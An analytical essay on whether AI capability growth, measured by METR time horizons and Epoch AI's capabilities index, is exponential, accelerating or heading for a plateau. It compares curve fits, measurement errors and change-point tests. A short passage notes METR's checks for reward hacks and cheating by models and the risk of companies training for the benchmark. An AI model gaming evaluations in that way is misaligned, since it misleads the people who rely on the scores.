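On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for publicly available models on METR's enlarged suite, which includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

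A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it does not clearly show a speed-up or a slowdown since January. The tasks have also changed, and changing them can shift the doubling time by this much, as it did between the original suite and version 1.1.

The longer tasks let the measure cover a wider range, but human completion times for some tasks are still unmeasured. Timing a single long task properly would take several experts a week or more each.

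### How much do errors in the human times matter?

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This widened the confidence intervals on the time horizons by 14%. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

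METR expects an error in the opposite direction, saying its times are probably too long because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does equivalent work every day.

The doubling time is much more stable and changes by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every estimate of human completion time is too short by the same factor, correcting the error multiplies every model's time horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose the correct time is *t*^1.1 rather than *t*, so that long tasks are underestimated by a larger factor than short ones. Every time horizon is then raised to the power 1.1, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 7/1.1, or about 6.4 months.

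ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. The published data are not enough to test for this, so ErnestScribbler asks METR for the information needed. Until it can be tested, the growth rate is more trustworthy than the hours estimated for any one model, which are rough.

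### Is a tenfold increase always the same gain?

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve *f*, which could be steep in some places and flat in others but had the same shape for every model:

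log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂(*t*))

In a fuller version, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. They compared both versions with a variant of METR's method that uses the same slope for every model. To test the predictions, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both new versions predicted better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

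The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs little extra ability to cross that range, although doing so appears as nearly four doublings on METR's chart. So moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

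Models of the GPT-4 era crossed this stretch, so part of their apparent progress required little improvement in ability. The flatness may also help explain why the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks. Where the success curve is nearly level, a small shift in the results moves the 50% point a long way.

The new curves change estimates of more recent growth less, because they improve predictions mainly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and nearly match the old curves for the strongest models. Even among the weaker models, most individual comparisons are too uncertain to show which curve predicts better, so the evidence for the new curves comes from the pooled results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

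They also compared METR's published time horizons with the ability scores from their own fuller model, which are equivalent to *a*. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore track ability at software tasks better than it tracks hours. This supports using the chart to compare models, but it weakens the interpretation that made the measure attractive, which is that it shows how long a task AI can complete.

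The existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and the curve of difficulty against human time may not stay straight beyond that. If ability rose steadily, the time horizon would shoot up where the curve is flat and appear to slow where it is steep, only because the horizon is measured in human time. The week-long tasks in METR's November update lie in this range, so a bend in the time-horizon chart there could come from a change in how fast models improve or in how difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian's plots of difficulty against human time could help to tell which.

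### The critics and METR's replies

METR largely agrees with its critics on several points. It agrees that it had too few long tasks, and in January it described the confidence intervals as still very wide. It also agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In its own studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

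AI companies can also train for the test. Nguyen and Fithian list a December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, among the earlier critiques. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests models on them only through providers that retain no data. These precautions and the checks for reward hacks protect against leaked answers and cheating, but they don't stop a company from training on many similar problems, perhaps without METR in mind. Such training can bring real gains in software work, but the time horizon would then rise faster than ability at work that companies can't train for in this way.

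METR's November judgement tasks are relevant to that concern. Models did poorly on them, which suggests that progress on checkable work does not automatically carry over to tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. These results are harder to turn into a trend because the time-horizon equation requires each result to be a success or a failure. METR staff can say whether they find a proposed test useful, but that opinion must first be scored as one or the other.

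METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so AI might manage day-long tasks in one field and only minute-long ones in another. In follow-up work, it found that time horizons in other fields started from different levels but grew exponentially at similar rates. If that holds generally, the chart's doubling time could apply to many fields where its task lengths do not.

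The method becomes unreliable in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in April 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work. A weak link means a small slope *b*. Since the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*), raising *a* by *b* doubles the horizon. This takes a substantial improvement when the slope is 0.6, but only a sixth as much when it is 0.1, and noise in the results can then double or halve the horizon.

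The sharpest criticism is Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. He uses an extrapolation from ECI scores that puts the frontier's 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his central figure for Google's, so the internal time horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he uses the same models on both sides, the gaps shrink to the factors of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier.

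These comparisons do not test METR's measurements directly. The 26.7 hours comes from converting one index into another, in a range where METR had called its readings unreliable, so the gap includes conversion errors as well as the real difference between tidy tasks and everyday research. METR had also warned that its time horizons would not carry over to such work. The main disagreement is about how fast time horizons grow in messy work. If they are short but double about as fast as METR's, they will reach today's benchmark levels after a delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap would take about a year and a half to close. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly is evidence against such fast growth, but it covers only one company from June to October.

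## Can the shape of the curve so far show whether a plateau is coming?

According to Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 update, the exponential trend in the time horizon has not broken. This is weaker evidence against a coming plateau than it may seem, because a quantity that will level off can stay very close to an exponential curve until it has covered much of the distance to its ceiling. The trend so far is therefore consistent with both continued growth and a plateau.

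### How late the bend appears

The usual model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Its height *y* at time *x* is

*y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*x*))

where *L* is the ceiling. Epoch AI uses the same function to turn capability into an expected benchmark score, but here it describes growth over time. The midpoint is at *x* = 0, where the curve stands at half its ceiling. Times before the midpoint are negative, and one unit of *x* is the time in which the early curve grows by a factor of e.

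Long before the midpoint, e^(−*x*) is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference, and *y* is very nearly *L* × e^*x*. That is an exponential curve. Anyone who extrapolates it will overshoot the S-curve by the factor

(*L* × e^*x*)/*y* = 1 + e^*x*

For an S-curve that doubles every four months at the start, the gap develops like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Months from the midpoint | Exponential divided by S-curve | Doubling time at that moment |
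|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −26.5 | 1.01 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | −12.7 | 1.11 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | −6.3 | 1.33 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 8 months |
| 75% | +6.3 | 4 | 16 months |
| 90% | +12.7 | 10 | 40 months |

When the curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% too high, and time horizon measurements are far too imprecise to reveal that gap. The 95% interval that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. If measurements are typically wrong by a factor of two, the bend starts to become noticeable only when the curve reaches about half its ceiling, roughly 13 months after it passed a tenth. Over those 13 months, the horizon grows fivefold, rather than the ninefold that the exponential would have given.

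In practice, an analyst has to estimate the early exponential from the data. If the fit includes the recent models, the line tilts towards them and hides part of the bend. More models help because random errors partly cancel, but errors shared by all the recent models don't cancel.

If growth follows a logistic curve, an unbroken trend still rules out low ceilings. If the frontier is within a factor of two of the early exponential, the ceiling is more than twice the present level. For a horizon of about one 40-hour working week, that means a ceiling above 80 hours, which is only one doubling away. If measurements were accurate to within 25% and still showed no departure from the exponential, the ceiling would be more than five times the present level. A sudden stop, for instance because funding collapsed, would not be preceded by a gradual slowdown in the curve.

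### Why METR does not fit an S-curve

METR says on its time-horizon page that it fits an exponential instead of a logistic curve because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. When only the left side is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The formula shows how wild. Let *E* be the value that the early exponential has reached on some date, and *y* the horizon actually measured. Rearranging the logistic equation gives

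*L* = *E* × *y*/(*E* − *y*)

The estimate of the ceiling depends on the small difference between the time horizon an exponential predicts and the one measured. If the exponential predicts 10 hours, a measured horizon of 9 hours implies a ceiling of 90 hours, 9.5 hours implies 190, and 9.9 hours implies 990. A measurement of 10 hours or more implies no ceiling. A measurement error of 10%, far smaller than the real uncertainty, can therefore change the forecast from an imminent plateau to endless growth.

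METR also argues that a logistic curve is a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing down. This argument is weaker, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would show no slowdown yet either, and would fit the data so far almost as well as an exponential. METR is right that a ceiling estimated by fitting a logistic curve would mean little. But an exponential forecast does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that any ceiling is too far away to matter.

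In its March 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted the data from AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than either alternative. This showed that growth had been faster than linear, which is also true of the first half of an S-curve.

### Four curves through the same data

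*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) tested more shapes on newer data, covering models up to GPT-5.2. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. Moss did both at once, using an item response model that also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He tried four shapes for how ability changes with a model's release date.

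Ability is measured on a scale where each doubling of the time horizon counts as roughly the same gain, so a straight line in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially. The table gives Moss's average dates for AI reaching a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, each followed by its 95% interval. He mentions 125 years as the level at which forecasters at the AI Futures Project might expect AI to automate coding.

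| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Doubling time shrinks | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Doubling time can shrink or lengthen | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
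| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. Moss compared them using a score that measures how well a curve predicts each result from all the others, and their scores differed by at most about six points. This procedure tests whether a curve can fill a gap among existing models, where the four curves nearly coincide. They diverge only after the last data point, so the forecast depends largely on what the forecaster already believed about the likely shape, as Moss emphasises.

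He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The estimated date hardly moved from his starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about the date.

The power law came closest to giving an answer. It can bend either way, and the fit favoured a shrinking doubling time over a lengthening one. This is weak evidence against a plateau, because the saturating curve fitted just as well. An S-curve in ability gets steeper before it flattens, so a recent speed-up is consistent with either runaway growth or the middle of an S-curve.

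A METR researcher objected that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss added the older models and found the four scores even closer together, within about three points. With the older models included, the trend also has a visible kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth curve does not fit well.

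Moss warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treats the recorded human times as exact. The forecast also depends on the required success rate and how the task is chosen. For an 80% horizon of one month, the linear curve gives February 2029 if the task is of average difficulty for its length, but October 2030 if it is picked at random from all tasks of that length, because random picks include some very hard tasks that lower the success rate. This 20-month difference is twice the gap between the linear and quadratic dates in the table. The size of the effect is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were far shorter.

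"S-curve" can also mean two different forecasts, depending on whether the curve is in hours or in ability. Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and will level off at 64 hours, about 12 doublings later. If the S-curve is in hours, its midpoint is at 32 hours, one doubling from the end. If it is in ability, and each doubling is an equal step, the midpoint is at about one hour, after six doublings. The doubling time then lengthens over the remaining six, which would give a forecaster much more warning. The difference between the two forecasts would change if doublings are not equal steps in difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian found that they are not, at least for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

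### The S-curve of February 2026

Moss included the saturating curve mainly for completeness. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that it deserved to be taken seriously. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original measurements, in hours, of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The midpoint of their curve is 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth had already passed its steepest point when they wrote.

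They meant this to show that existing exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a firm forecast, and they said continued exponential growth was also plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the claim that the midpoint has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

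The evidence for the June midpoint was weak. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date: Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve also has three adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two, and the researchers judged it on the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge this and point out that METR's trend has the same weakness.

The way they measured errors matters more. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a miss of 30 minutes counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons on the original tasks were 8.5 and 138 minutes. The misses are 1.7 and 27.6 minutes, so after squaring, GPT-5's counts about 260 times as much. A curve can therefore be wrong by a large factor about every early model and still have a small total error, as long as it passes close to the last few.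 METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same everywhere. Exponential growth means growing by the same ratio in each period, so the logarithm is the more natural choice for testing it.

The S-curve did very well on mean squared error, the measure it was fitted to minimise. Its error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means it typically missed by about 5 minutes instead of 18. Ge and colleagues themselves say such comparisons are unfair, because the methods used to fit the curves minimise different kinds of error.

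### What the next models did to the ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so doubling the fitted curve's height at its June midpoint gives a rough estimate of its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of a little over two and a quarter hours. The curve runs within minutes of most of the data, so in June it must have been at or below about that height, which puts its ceiling below about five hours.

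The fit does not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for that model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart on which the next model released after the analysis lands far from the fitted curve. The essay's general point is that every exponential must bend eventually, but nothing makes it bend when someone happens to analyse it.

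METR's January 2026 tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the comparison with the ceiling needs care. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it just under eight hours. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above that, but its interval extended below it, so that result alone would not have shown that the ceiling had been passed.

The November results are much harder to reconcile with the adjusted ceiling, because a horizon of a 40-hour week is about five times that ceiling. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the enlarged suite are estimates, and some may be far off. But for the ceiling to hold, they would have to be five times too long overall. The largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered for the earlier tasks was a factor of 2.3.

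So the ceiling of a few hours and the midpoint of June 2025 were both wrong, though higher ceilings remain possible. Refitting a logistic curve to the new data will give a later midpoint and a higher ceiling, which may also prove wrong once the next models are tested.

### Growth built from several S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second argument does not depend on that one curve. They argue that a long exponential trend can consist of several technologies, each of which levels off.

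Aircraft speed records, for example, rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, according to Astral Codex Ten. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, which is still the record because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

For language models, Ge and colleagues propose two components. Base capability comes from training on large amounts of data and from the size of the model. Reasoning capability comes from later training in working through a problem step by step. They multiply the two:

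horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the last factor is 1 for a model without reasoning. The researchers chose multiplication because they think reasoning boosts what the base model can already do and is of no use without a strong one. When each component follows its own S-curve, the fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. According to this fit, base capability was already levelling off when reasoning became the main source of improvement.

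They also prove a theorem about an idealised version with *k* components. Each is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and the midpoints are a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α)

Each factor grows like e^*x* well before its midpoint and stays close to 1 well after it. The product of all *k* factors therefore grows like e^(*kx*) at first, and roughly like e^((*k* − *j*)*x*) once *j* of them have levelled off. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter and 1. So the product keeps rising by a multiple in each period until the last factor levels off.

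But the researchers note that the multiple shrinks along the way. If there are three components and the doubling time starts at four months, it rises to about six months after the first midpoint and twelve after the second, and then growth stops. A forecaster would see two clear slowdowns before the plateau.

By contrast, the time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. The two-part model can allow for this because its reasoning component starts only with the first reasoning model in September 2024, whereas the theorem can't because it assumes every component is already growing at the start.

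Steady growth over many years requires new sources of improvement to replace old ones as they fade. For example, if each new method eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, and a new one takes over every 16 months, the horizon doubles every four months on average. On a logarithmic axis, this growth looks like a nearly straight line with small ripples. The line shows that new methods have arrived on time so far, but not whether anyone has found the next one.

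AI progress shows some sign of slowing and then speeding up again when a new method takes over. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the recent growth of about tenfold a year, describes METR's chart of 80% horizons as nearly flat after GPT-4, then rising rapidly as companies scaled up training by trial and error, then returning to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. If that is right, someone who predicted a plateau during the flat stretch would have described the recent data correctly but still got the forecast wrong. However, the pattern could also be noise, since it includes only one clear change of method.

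### Does the two-part model survive?

The two-part model fitted METR's estimates less closely than the simple S-curve, with a mean squared error of 204 against 27. Replacing its two S-curves with exponentials raised the error to 2,875. Ge and colleagues take this as evidence that, within their framework, components that level off are more plausible than ones that keep growing. These errors were calculated in raw minutes on the same data used to fit the models. The simple S-curve had the smallest error of all the models compared, but its predicted ceiling was exceeded within a year.

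The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it as reasoning levels off. Extending the long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, from GPT-5's horizon on the newer tasks gives about 16 hours by late November 2026, and the two-part model would give less. The models METR tested in November were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. Both forecasts were too low, but the one with the plateau was further off.

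The 2026 results count against the predicted date of the plateau more than against the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues write that if their model is accurate, "new breakthroughs are necessary to sustain exponential growth", and they leave it to specialists to judge whether to expect any. The 2026 results don't contradict that. The horizon may have kept growing because reasoning had more room to improve than the fit allowed, or because a newer method took over from it. A single curve of horizons against dates looks the same in both cases, although in the first, the gains from reasoning may still run out later.

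The idea also becomes untestable if people can call anything a breakthrough after the fact. A defender can explain continued growth by saying that a new method must have arrived, and a plateau by saying that none did. Ge and colleagues avoided this for reasoning by putting a date on its midpoint. For the next component, a forecaster would have to name the method in advance, say how far it could raise the time horizon, and measure its contribution separately, for example by testing the same base model with and without it.

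## How long does it take to notice that progress has changed speed?

During 2024, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's first estimate of when this happened used data up to 17 December 2025, so it came at least 20 months after the change. Part of the delay is unavoidable because a change of pace at first produces only a tiny gap between new results and the old trend line, which is hard to distinguish from the usual scatter in scores.

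### One line or two

The usual method is change-point detection. An analyst fits one straight line to the frontier, then fits two lines that meet at a bend. The two lines always fit at least as closely, because they have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) and a single line has only a starting level and a slope. The analyst therefore applies a penalty for each extra number and accepts the bend only if the fit improves by more than the total penalty.

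Two common scores do this, and lower is better on both:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln(*L*)

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted line.

Epoch AI applied both scores to the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fitted best, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

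| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Adding the bend improved the likelihood term by about 9. Its two extra parameters add a penalty of 4 on the AIC and, with 17 data points, 5.7 on the BIC, so the model with the bend scores better on both.

After 20 months, the evidence for a near doubling of the pace was modest. Epoch AI calculated from the BIC that the data favour a bend over a straight line by a factor of 5.7. When it resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bend scored better 90% of the time on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC. Searching thousands of dates also makes a chance bend more likely than the penalty for one extra parameter accounts for.

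### The study of April 2026

Because a curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, Epoch AI's study of 16 April 2026 judged curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data (a method called an expanding window). They scored each curve by its typical error at several distances, from the next model to a year ahead. They had chosen six months as the main distance beforehand, as a compromise between predicting far enough ahead and having enough data to check the predictions.

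They compared eight curves, where *y* is the score and *t* is time:

| Curve | Formula | Can it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | two lines, with a jump allowed | Yes |
| Line with at most one bend | one or two joined lines | Yes |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*), *c* ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*², *c* ≥ 0 | No |
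| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, *p* > 1 | No |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*), *c* > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | No |

Progress sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up, and a single line predicted it best.

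More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between successive records and used a value for every day. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

Epoch AI could not establish what kind of acceleration had taken place. It tested how robust each best-fitting curve was by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. On any single measure, several accelerating curves fit almost as well as the best one. Some describe a pace that rose once and then held steady, while others describe one that keeps rising, including a hyperbola, on which the score becomes infinite on a particular date. These curves give similar scores for 2025 but vastly different ones for 2028.

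The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it did not test whether a plateau was approaching, because none of its eight curves levels off. Only the two with separate or joined lines could have shown a slowdown, and even those would have continued up or down in a straight line. When Moss included a curve that levels off, it fitted METR's data about as well as the others.

The winning curve also depends on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in August 2024, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. Scoring the curve on later data doesn't remove this advantage, because the researchers already knew that the distinction between reasoning models and other models would matter.

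### April or September 2024?

In September 2026 Epoch AI repeated the comparison with newer scores, this time splitting the data at the release of the first reasoning models instead of searching for a date.

| | First analysis | September 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the change | 8 April 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 14 |
| First models included | December 2021 | March 2023 |
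| Do the lines have to meet? | Yes | No |
| Delay between the change and the latest data | 20 months | almost 24 months |

The April 2026 study falls between the two, 19 months after the first reasoning models.

Both analyses show the pace roughly doubling, but they give different dates for the change. In the first analysis, the 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That range is 17 months wide and still ends before the first reasoning model came out.

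The rule that the lines must meet probably explains much of the difference. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace. Joined lines can't include a jump like this, so the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the higher level in time.

The September analysis begins with GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above the line fitted to the models of its era. Starting with such a high score flattens that line, which makes the later speed-up look larger.

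Epoch AI's current scores also show how little an analyst could have known at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the two models that began the new trend, scored 136.6. The 90% range for the next record on the older trend went up to 137.7, so that score was still within it. The full o1, released that December, scored about 3.5 points above the range, so a careful analyst might have noticed a change after three months.

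The apparent speedup could still have been a single jump, because the record rose at only 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. The faster run of records that began in November 2025 made a lasting pace of 14 points a year much easier to see.

### How long a halving would stay hidden

Suppose the ECI frontier slows overnight from 14 points a year to 7:

| Months since the slowdown | Gain on the old line | Actual gain | Gap |
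|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

The 13 records set from September 2024 to June 2026 typically lie about one point from the line that Epoch AI fitted to them. The furthest is GPT-5 Pro, 2.2 points below. The scores themselves are also uncertain. For example, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record allows for both kinds of error. Six months after the last model in the fit, that range extends to about 3.7 points below the line.

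If progress slowed to half speed, a typical new record would still be just inside the range after six months but well outside it after a year. A smaller slowdown, from 14 points a year to 11, would take about 15 months to produce a gap of 3.7 points.

Several low results in a row are stronger evidence of a slowdown than one, but records come too rarely to make it much quicker to notice one. The 13 records came 53 days apart on average, or three or four every six months. They would probably come less often in a slowdown, because fewer new models would beat the old record.

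Progress appeared to slow between April and October 2025. From o3 to GPT-5 Pro, the record fell by about 3.5 points relative to the trend line, the gap that halving the rate of progress would produce in six months. GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the line less than ten weeks later.

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, each update refits all the models together, so a model's score can also change later, even if nobody has tested it again. In the data for the first analysis of the 2024 speed-up, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Differences of a point or two are therefore too small to support a claim about the latest few months.

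### Early calls

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. On the September 2026 scores, the highest score rose by 0.3 points in the twelve months after GPT-4's release, which would count as a plateau. But GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide, so the true increase could have been a few points.

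Progress continued behind the leader. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and its Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 the following February. OpenAI had been far enough ahead that a rival could gain seven points while the record barely moved. A forecaster who looked only at the record could easily have wrongly concluded that the technology had reached a limit.

In November 2024, Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from training ever larger models. Many people concluded that scaling would no longer bring much improvement. The record score at the time was o1-mini's 136.6, and a year later it was 150.3.

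The reports concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and they may have been right that the companies were disappointed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored five points lower than o1, released two months earlier. But it scored about two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, so the index shows no slowdown even in the older approach. It was a mistake to treat trouble with pretraining as a forecast for AI as a whole, because models improved by reasoning training were already on sale.

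In the spring of 2026, some people thought AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was roughly on trend.

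A reader pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores. The outside estimate used converted scores so that Mythos could be plotted alongside OpenAI's and Google's models. Because Anthropic had been behind, a model that caught up looked like an acceleration on a chart of Anthropic's models but like ordinary progress on a chart of every company's models.

Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line in April and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it in June, both within the usual scatter. By September the line had risen to 165, while the record score was still 162.5. The index had shown no evidence of a new, faster trend.

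### Is Claude Fable 5.2 the start of a new trend?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the models on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, the highest so far. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from 1 September, gives 167.9 for the release date, with a 90% range from 164.4 to 173.9. The comparison is a fair test of the line because Epoch AI fitted it before it had any score for the model.

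Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of the trend. No earlier record in the reasoning era had been even 2 points above the line. The result is at the top of the range, a level that about one new record in twenty should reach or exceed if the trend has not changed. That is unusual but not extraordinary, particularly since people pay attention to results that stand out. If four new records each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of landing above the range, there would be a 19% chance of at least one doing so.

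Part of the gap may come from changes to the scores. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the value the line predicts for late September. By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed the model at 169. If the change raised all the recent models by about 3 points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the range. If it raised only GPT-6 Astra, the whole 6-point gap remains. Refitting the line to the November scores would show which case is closer to the truth.

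Even taken at face value, a single score of 174 changes the trend only a little. Adding it to the 13 earlier records raises the fitted slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year.

On 17 November Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching the same level makes it less likely that one model's score was a fluke. But it doesn't show that progress has sped up, because results so close together give almost no information about the slope.

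Todd's possible explanations for Mythos also apply here. One was an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring forward gains that Anthropic couldn't repeat at the same rate. He took Mythos's price, about five times higher, as a sign of a much larger model. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so there is no such sign here, although a company can cut prices for many reasons. Another explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold makes this more plausible than it was in the spring.

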